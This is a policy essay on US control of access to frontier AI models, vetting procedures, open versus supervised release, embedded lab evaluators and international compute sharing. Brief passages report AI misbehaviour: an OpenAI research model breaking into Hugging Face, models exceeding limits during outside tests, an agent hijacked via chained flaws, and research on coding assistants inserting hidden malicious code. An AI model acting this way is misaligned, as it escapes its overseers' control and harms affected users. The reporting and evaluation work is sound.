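The government treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to officials before launching it on 26 June and, at their request, first released it to a small group of users. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that the government approved access customer by customer. O'Brien also describes the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* calls them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. OpenAI did not name them publicly at the time.

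OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The wider launch followed in July. Quartz (2026) reported that the restrictions had gone beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the arrangement was not sustainable in the long term.

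The request was voluntary, but OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse. The government had just taken a competitor's flagship model off the market, and OpenAI was considering selling its shares to the public.

### A framework that few people have seen

The June order gave the agencies 60 days to write the framework. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented the document to selected companies without letting anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that those companies were still essentially relying on memory in September, and that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models.

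Some of the framework's contents have leaked. People briefed on it told Axios in another *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It doesn't cover open models once their developers have released them. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about.

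People with opposite views on regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules for AI, argued that a rulebook can't work if only technology companies know its contents, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Semafor also reported a worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

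It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. The questions might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers possible. But neither risk explains why a hospital can't find out who counts as a trusted partner or where to apply.

It was also unclear which part of the government would decide. The June order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but that department issued the letters and tested the models in June. By late August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme, and its deputy director wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The day after Lutnick approved his list, outsiders still did not know which companies were on it (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

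The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, partly because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. But this also means it sometimes benefits when a software flaw goes unrepaired. It used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. In 2017 hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. An agency with this conflict of interest is not the best judge of which foreign companies should get a tool for repairing their software. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would instead put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing frontier models.

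In late September Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies will use outside auditors and board committees to check their safety controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor. The accord mainly concerns how companies control their models, so it doesn't settle how to choose users.

By December, officials were no longer approving every user of the strongest models. Anthropic shares vetting with the government only for its Specialized tier, and OpenAI runs its own checks for Daybreak. This is closer to April's arrangement than to late June's, except that the government now helps choose who gets the most dangerous permissions.

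### Foreign users and allied governments

The June directive restricted access by nationality, so a French engineer at a bank in New York lost access just as an officer in a hostile intelligence service did. The letter of 26 June corrected this for the foreign staff of approved organisations, which suggests that officials had come to see a person's employer as a better guide to trustworthiness than nationality.

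Organisations outside the United States waited longer. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic had opened Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries only a month earlier. A foreign electricity company could meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still need approval from officials in Washington, who were not accountable to it or to its government.

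South Korea provides the best public example of what a government can add to vetting. According to Semafor, American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic can check a company's registration and security certificates, but it may not know who secretly influences the company, whereas an intelligence agency might. Outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion was justified, and a wrongly suspected company would need a way to respond.

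Britain's AI Security Institute had helped make Fable safe enough to release by testing its safeguards before launch. Anthropic said the directive covered every foreign national, so it would have shut out the British testers too. Unlike most allies, Britain can offer the companies skilled testing in return for early access, but this did not protect it from a sudden cut-off.

European officials were frustrated that they depended on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to remove it from the European market. Neither power would help a European hospital get a model that the United States had ordered a company to withhold. European officials responded with new calls for "AI sovereignty", and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7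 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

India responded to American conditions on supercomputers by building its own, the Param. America's allies now have a quicker alternative, because Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download. Every sudden suspension makes those models more attractive, even to governments that would rather buy from America. The United States may decide that a particular threat justifies a suspension anyway, but its June suspension was over a jailbreak that apparently gave attackers nothing new.

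### What governments know and what companies know

The South Korean case supports letting governments block an applicant based on secret intelligence. Governments also have a better claim than companies to decide who should be protected first. If a model can help only some hospitals in the months before attackers catch up, the choice of hospitals affects the public, and voters can't remove Anthropic's vetting staff. Anthropic accepts part of this argument and wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

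Companies generally know their models better than governments do. Anthropic could compare the Amazon jailbreak with the abilities of eight other models and show that it added little. But the government also had expertise. American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before launch, and Anthropic says researchers at the testing centre agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The problem in June may have been that the officials who could issue an order didn't first ask those who understood the model.

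Companies' commercial interests make them unreliable judges of their own products. Anthropic was assessing a weakness in a model it had just put on sale, and like OpenAI it was considering selling shares to the public. Companies also have reasons to favour large customers and to delay access for start-ups whose products compete with theirs. Amazon, whose report led to the shutdown, backs Anthropic but also sells AI models itself. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a government should test a company's complaint before shutting down another company's model because of it.

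Governments can be partial too. Before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. The order may have been punishment, but OpenAI also faced restrictions despite having no such dispute with the administration, which makes that less likely. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the different treatment reflected different risks.

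Trump has also suggested that the government own part of the leading AI companies. Officials would then decide which customers could buy from a company the government partly owned, and which could buy from its rivals.

Neither companies nor governments give rejected applicants much explanation, but a government's refusal can do more damage. A bank that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI. If the government keeps the bank off its lists, the bank may lose access to every frontier model that American companies make. A government therefore needs stricter procedures than a company does, even if its officials are just as careful.

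The December arrangement seems better than the June one because companies can admit most users, while the government can block particular applicants or help vet applicants for the few permissions that could endanger a power grid. It still doesn't settle how an applicant can challenge a mistake.

### What a fair process would contain

The United States already has a fairer procedure for ordinary exports. A company that wants to sell a sensitive machine abroad applies to the same department that wrote to Anthropic, but gets protections that nobody offered in June.

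| | Ordinary American export licence | Trusted partner under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in the export regulations | None in the order |
| Reasons | In writing, as far as national security allows, with 20 days to respond | Not required |
| Deadline | 90 days, unless the case goes to the president | No deadline for choosing partners |
| Appeal | To a senior official in the department | None in the order |
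| Independent audit | Congress's auditors have reviewed the system several times | None in the order |

Published criteria could be short. An applicant might have to run or defend an important service, meet a stated security standard, and be free of control by a hostile government. Small organisations would need a way to qualify, perhaps through a shared security team, or the rural hospitals named in the June order would rarely get access. The government could publish these criteria without revealing any of its classified tests.

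Giving reasons is harder when the evidence is secret. An official could at least tell the South Korean company that it had failed the test of foreign control, and whether selling a subsidiary would help. Since 1997, Britain has also used lawyers with security clearances in cases such as deportation on national security grounds. The lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues against it on the person's behalf, but generally can't discuss it with them, even to ask whether a damaging report is wrong. This is much worse than an open hearing, but better than having nobody challenge the evidence.

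The 90-day limit for export licences is too long for cyber models. Glasswing's first partners had as little as 49 days to spare in the earlier example, so a 90-day wait for approval could have left them 41 days late. A two-week limit would be more useful and would match Anthropic's target for Red Team applicants. If officials missed the deadline, the company could go ahead for ordinary defensive work but would still need permission to test a power grid.

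A government that believes a model is helping attackers can't wait two weeks to act. It could suspend access at once, but it should have to give the developer its evidence within a few days, and the suspension should lapse after a fixed period unless an independent panel renews it. Under this rule, Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models to the panel in the first week. The drawback is that the government would sometimes have to reveal a source or let a suspension end.

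Members of an appeals panel should not have made the original decision, and they should not work for the AI company, the Commerce Department or the NSA. The panel would need members with security clearances and members who understand AI models. Few people have both qualifications, and many of those who do have worked for one of these organisations. Allied governments could nominate members for cases that concern their own companies, though the US government might be reluctant to show those nominees its intelligence.

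An auditor could check for favouritism by taking 200 decided applications, removing the names, and asking a second team to decide them again. Suppose the second team disagreed with 30 of the original decisions. If 15 of those decisions had helped large firms and 15 had hurt them, the reviewers would look careless. If 27 had helped large firms, the auditor would have good reason to suspect bias. Some applicants, such as the operator of a national power grid, would be recognisable even without their names, but the test would work for most banks and hospitals.

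The number of staff a government needs depends on how many applications it reviews. If officials spent two hours on each of 200,000 applications, which is in line with Anthropic's forecast of demand, they would need 400,000 hours, or about 220 people for a year. A government could pay for that, but it would struggle to find 220 people who understand both cybersecurity and intelligence reports. If it reviewed only the riskiest 1% of applications, about 22 people could spend 20 hours on each.

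## When is open release better than supervised access?

The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June, but nobody could have shut off a model that people had already downloaded. Open release therefore protects access equally for a hospital that depends on the model and for a thief who uses it.

### What users gain from having the file

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for publishing model weights. One advantage is privacy, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines never has to send patient records, or details of an unpatched server, to an AI company. It can also train the model further on those records, or teach it a language the original handles badly. Companies that sell closed models allow some of this, but they set the terms and the price.

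Downloading a model also spares users the cost of training one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took about $6 million of computing at early 2024 prices, far less than a frontier model costs now but far more than most universities can afford. Users still have to pay to run the model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed in July 2024 that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He added that many organisations did not want to depend on a model they could not run themselves. Canada's prime minister made a similar point about countries after the June suspension.

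Open release can be better for scientific research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior that have to include abusive posts. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to see and alter its weights.

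The last argument for open release is that it gives users more power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it, while anyone with a model's weights can decide differently. Shevlane correctly replies that people who download a model get no say over how others use it, but many users only want control over their own copy. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open models won't reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing, and that many scientific questions can't be answered from the weights without the training data.

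### What the developer gives up

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but they argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They point out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and train it in harmful skills that the developer never tested for, and that the developer can neither see this nor take the model back.

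Kapoor and colleagues agree with nearly all of this, and OpenAI gave a similar warning when it published open-weight models in 2025. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm follows.

Supporters of openness often cite open-source software, where publishing the code helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Seger and colleagues test this analogy with five questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They ask whether attackers could get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers and defenders can each use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and whether those fixes can reach everyone. For software, the answers generally favour openness, because attackers would find many flaws anyway and a patch usually solves the problem. Flaws in an AI model are harder to fix, since developers often don't know what inside the model causes them.

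Users also have less reason to install a safety update to a model than a software patch. A patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update usually removes something the model could do, and someone who wanted that ability will keep the old copy. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and software fixes aren't always quick either, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports to maintainers shows.

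### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse, with these results as of early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Faking sexual images of real people |
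|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or celebrities |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, scanning one's own code, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down |
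| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Large numbers of images, and models tuned to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them | Models already released will stay in use |

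They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws and considerable for the images. Release is equally irreversible in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from how much the model adds and how well people can respond.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be right, but they aren't enough to show that open models had increased the danger. An analyst can also choose whether to compare an open model with older technology or with a closed model. A comparison with a closed model has to account for attackers getting past its safeguards too.

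### What has changed since 2024

Newer evidence weakens the verdict on cybersecurity. Business Today's report on CyberCartel lists Kimi, a Chinese family of open-weight models, among the models the gang allegedly used, so the claim in step 4 that no such case is known is out of date. The gang also used Claude and Grok, so it is unclear how much Kimi added. The assumption in step 6 that defenders would keep the better tools may hold only briefly after each new frontier model, because open models are an estimated four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

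Capable open models also became much more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, under a licence that let almost anyone use and modify it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tested what an attacker could do by training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available, but not substantially more capable overall. This is close to what step 4 requires, though OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

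American policy favoured openness in the same period. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left release decisions to developers but directed the government to support open models, partly because many businesses and agencies have data they can't send to a supplier. The White House framework of August 2026 also reportedly exempts released open models. The European Union exempts open models from some of its documentation rules, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

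As open models improve, the marginal-risk test gets easier to pass. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish models that each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a serious attack. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together they have added two points. A government could catch this combined increase by also measuring risk against a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. That measure is less useful to a single developer, because holding back its own model doesn't remove the other nine.

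### Comparing the two with numbers

Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. A simple sum can do that.

*Net value = benefit per legitimate user × number of users − added probability of serious misuse × cost of that misuse*

In a hypothetical case, a model is worth $1,000 to each legitimate user over its useful life. Open release would reach a million of them, and supervised access 200,000. Open release adds 2% to the chance of an attack costing $100 billion, and supervised access adds 0.1%.

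*Open: $1,000 × 1,000,000 − 2% × $100 billion = −$1 billion*

*Supervised: $1,000 × 200,000 − 0.1% × $100 billion = +$100 million*

Supervised access wins by $1.1 billion. Each row of the next table starts from these values and changes one thing.

| What changes | Open | Supervised | Better choice | Where the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$1 billion | +$100 million | Supervised | |
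| Benefit per user rises to $3,000 | +$1 billion | +$500 million | Open | Above $2,375 |
| Open release reaches 3 million users | +$1 billion | +$100 million | Open | Above 2.1 million |
| Supervised access reaches 500,000 users | −$1 billion | +$400 million | Supervised | No flip |
| Added probability under open release falls to 0.5% | +$500 million | +$100 million | Open | Below 0.9% |
| Cost of an attack falls to $20 billion | +$600 million | +$180 million | Open | Below about $42 billion |

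People can honestly disagree about the probability by enough to change the choice. The model should be published if the probability is 0.5% but not if it is 2%, and no experiment so far can show which estimate is right. Even at 0.5%, supervised access would be better if it could reach more than 600,000 people, so a company that wants to justify keeping a model closed has a good reason to process applications faster.

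Now suppose an equivalent open model already exists. A criminal gains nothing from a second one, so the added probability is zero either way. Honest users also gain less, perhaps $100 each from having another supplier. Open release is then worth $100 million and supervised access $20 million, but an added probability of 0.08% would cancel that $80 million difference. Open release is therefore better only if the existing model is very nearly as good at the dangerous task, which a similar score on a general test doesn't establish.

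In this sum, a dollar lost in an epidemic counts the same as a dollar saved on software. The sum also leaves out the value of independence from a foreign supplier. A country that had lost access to Mythos overnight might accept a worse total in return for a model nobody could take away.

### Getting the benefits without the file

Seger and colleagues asked what people want from openness and whether they could get it another way. Most of their alternatives give selected outsiders more access than a customer has, but less than a public download would provide.

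| Aim | Alternative | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Staged release, outside testers, rewards for reporting dangerous behaviour | Testers see less, and the developer may pick friendly ones |
| Safety research | A research API that lets trusted people retrain the model and examine more of it | Some work on the model's internals still needs nearly full access |
| New products | Add-ons that the developer reviews, or private downloads for vetted firms | Slower experiments, and a private copy can leak |
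| Shared control | Public involvement in decisions about development and release | Users still can't overrule the developer on their own machines |

They expected openness to help most with new products. They thought it would help safety research less than it might seem, because few academics had the computers to run the largest models. Rewards for reporting faults have a mixed record. When OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports of faults in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed.

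Selected testers can do better. In July 2025, American government specialists found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that operates a computer for its user. They at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

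Outside testing also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside partners, where the testers had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

### Can outsiders properly inspect a closed company?

Testing a finished model can't show how a company trained it, what went wrong during training, or what unreleased models are doing internally. Publishing the weights wouldn't show most of this either. The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a policy of publishing the weights of every product would not have exposed it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

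In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic started first. On 15 October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions for information such as customer data and details of model design (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

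Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the scheme as a substitute for publication. Some evidence about safety would help attackers or competitors if published, so assessors see it and report their conclusions. METR is the only group with this much access. Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security consultant objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He has a point about volume, since six people can read only some of the material, but they can choose what to read.

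OpenAI announced four narrower agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
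| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people and will publish two reports. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits in public essential. Transluce has a similar right, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

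Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for outside investigators until the company fired him, accused it of quietly abandoning the pledge. Both criticisms appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi welcomed the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

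OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and one of its managers said the access covers some of its researchers' most sensitive tools. Even if all of that is true, the critics would still be right about the promise, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

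I think the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of the terms. Anyone can study a released model to some extent, but only insiders can study an unreleased one, and an unreleased model caused the trouble in July. The four groups have good reputations, but OpenAI picked them, and it also approves each Transluce employee who takes part. Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that a developer might choose a "friendly" auditor, and proposed an independent body to allocate access.

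Inside access can therefore address part of the complaint about closed systems, because it can reveal training records and failures that no download would contain. METR's terms at Anthropic go much further than OpenAI's. But a sceptical professor in Nairobi would still need the weights to repeat the assessors' experiment.

### Opening later, or opening only some models

A developer can start with supervised access while people fix the flaws the model finds, and publish the weights later. Seger and colleagues suggest tracking how many new safeguards the supervised period requires. If the developer keeps having to add them, publication would probably go badly, because users could remove them all.

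Waiting to publish is valuable when the risk is uncertain. In the earlier hypothetical, suppose the 2% risk is an average of two equally likely cases, 0.2% and 3.8%, and that supervising the model for the first half of its useful life reveals which case is true. Assume benefits and risks are spread evenly over that life. Supervised access earns $50 million in the first half. In the safe case, the developer then publishes the model and the second half earns $400 million. In the dangerous case, the developer keeps supervising and earns another $50 million. The average total is $275 million, compared with $100 million for supervising throughout and a loss of $1 billion for publishing immediately.

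In practice, supervised access won't fully reveal the risk of open release, because attackers behave differently once they have the model's weights. Delaying release also deprives honest users of months of access and lets competitors take customers. If a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, most of the reason for waiting is gone.

The other compromise is for a developer to openly release models below some threshold of dangerous capability and supervise access to the rest. OpenAI in effect does this by giving away gpt-oss and reserving GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers. The developer has to test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and retrained it. Users may still find new abilities months after release by connecting the model to other tools, so the threshold needs a margin for error.

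How long a developer should wait before publishing a model depends on the danger. A model that finds software flaws could become reasonably safe to publish once users have installed most of the patches, perhaps within a year. One that helps design a virus may stay dangerous until vaccines or other defences are much better. A fixed release date lets users plan, but the defences may not be ready by then. A developer that promises only to publish "when it is safe" can delay for as long as the closed model makes money, unless somebody else decides when the model is safe.

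## How could researchers and countries without frontier models share in the benefits?

A professor in Nairobi who wants to test an American company's safety claims needs a model to study and a computer large enough to run it. Governments in richer countries already lend such computers to researchers, but mostly to their own residents. Sharing more widely would take agreements between countries. Most proposed agreements are modeled on those for nuclear energy, offering countries access to AI in return for promises about how they will develop and use it.

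### Public supercomputers

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the government is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that a new operations centre in San Diego will get $35 million over five years. The money will pay for coordination, training and a single website, but other organisations will have to provide the chips.

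NAIRR pools computers, data and models that universities, agencies and companies already own, so its total capacity is hard to state. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. By Bruch's count, NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026, though that figure tells us little about what they achieved with the access. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the work, including a model that identifies crop pests and another that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

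The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals was open to researchers and educators based in the United States. Reviewers judged whether each project was feasible and fitted the call's theme of safe and trustworthy AI, and whether the team was ready and needed the computers. The criteria did not include whether somebody could misuse the results. Applicants had to declare any export-controlled code and give the citizenship of team members, because some of the computers were at restricted federal sites. They also had to make all their results open and publishable. This openness helps the professor in Nairobi, who can read about the pest model, but it could also spread a dangerous finding. One NAIRR team has studied how to make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, research that is useful to both defenders and attackers.

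Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 NVIDIA chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge. Cambridge has also launched Zenith, which the university calls the country's largest AI-for-science platform. The government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 at a cost of over £1 billion, according to its science department, DSIT (2026). Dawn alone had supported more than 350 projects before its latest upgrade, according to Government Technology's *£36 million for Cambridge supercomputer*.

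AIRR allocates computing time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 hours and small firms up to 20,000, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Larger projects compete for time through calls such as the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026 and offered about 8 million hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. The time is free, but firms must pay a share of their project's other costs.

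Applicants to that call each reviewed up to five other proposals, in separate pools so that nobody could gain by marking down a direct rival. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers and chose among the strong ones partly by lottery. Britain could therefore compare the lottery's winners and losers to find out what access to a supercomputer adds.

Reviewers in the British call score how a team will handle ethical issues. But they are fellow applicants, who may know little about biosecurity, even though engineering biology is one of the call's priorities. The form also has a section on "trusted research", a British term for protecting work from hostile foreign interests, but reviewers don't score it. The government reserves the right to pause a project, but the reason it gives is to make room for urgent national work.

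By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 supercomputing sites as AI Factories, which offer firms training and advice as well as computing. One of the machines, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. Small firms and start-ups in the EU and some associated countries can apply for free time. Beginners can request up to 5,000 GPU hours, and large projects can request more than 50,000. European law directs these machines towards civilian uses, which should keep out weapons laboratories but is not a check on whether a civilian project could be misused. It is early to judge results because the EU chose most of the sites only in 2025.

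### Computing power or a finished model?

The largest British award is too small to train a frontier model. This assumes each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for the type of chip Isambard uses.

*1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations*

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. So the award covers a tenth of the computation needed to train a model that is now more than three years old, and all 8 million hours would cover a little over half. Belfield cites an estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard would need nearly 150 years to complete a run of that size.

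The same 1.4 million hours go much further with a model that somebody else has trained, enough for about 5 billion answers if a chip can produce one a second. A health ministry that wants to help nurses interpret symptoms therefore needs a finished model and a modest number of chips, while a researcher studying how training changes a model's behaviour needs to train one, even if it is small. For research that falls between these two, NAIRR also supports a service at Northeastern University meant to let researchers examine the internal workings of large models.

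Given these sums, light checks for misuse also seem reasonable for most public projects, because an AIRR award is too small to train a rival to Mythos. Biology is an exception. Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about as many as the largest British award provides. A team could use such an award to train a similar model with those viruses included, and the reviewer, a fellow applicant with five proposals to read, might not notice.

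### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a club of countries led by the United States and its democratic allies. The title deliberately echoes Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, which each country could treat as it liked.

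The countries that stand to gain most from AI would pay, and members in the global South would be the main recipients. O'Keefe suggests a menu from which each recipient could choose:

- cheaper use of frontier models
- help with adapting models to local needs
- reserved computing capacity for running them
- training for local staff and institutions
- cash

He wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding what to ask for, because some of them feel that the nuclear agency's benefit programmes delivered less than promised.

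The club's power would come from its control over the supply of chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Members could refuse to sell chips, or time on large cloud computers, to a country that stayed out. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would review each other, and the strongest members would also rely on their own intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

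Expulsion would work slowly, because chips that a country already has keep running. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips when the club expels it, the same number as a rival inside. If the rival's computing power doubles every year, the expelled country has an eighth as much after three years. But suppose better methods also halve the computing needed for any given task each year, and these methods leak out or appear in journals. After three years, the expelled country's old chips can do what 800,000 could do when it was expelled. It can therefore do more harm than before, even though it is far behind the rival. This makes control over the chip supply better for deciding who leads in AI than for keeping a particular dangerous ability from a country.

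O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses in his plan. It suits a world in which private companies build frontier models and governments regulate them in good faith, but a government may be much less strict with a model it is building for its own army. The plan also depends on money that might not come. Finally, China is trying to build its own chip industry, and its success would seriously weaken the plan unless China were included.

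### Four institutions, and some rivals

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a similar bargain involving four institutions that could develop one after another. Governments would first regulate domestic training runs that use about 10²⁶ operations or more. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, so that no single company or country controlled them.

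He thinks chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

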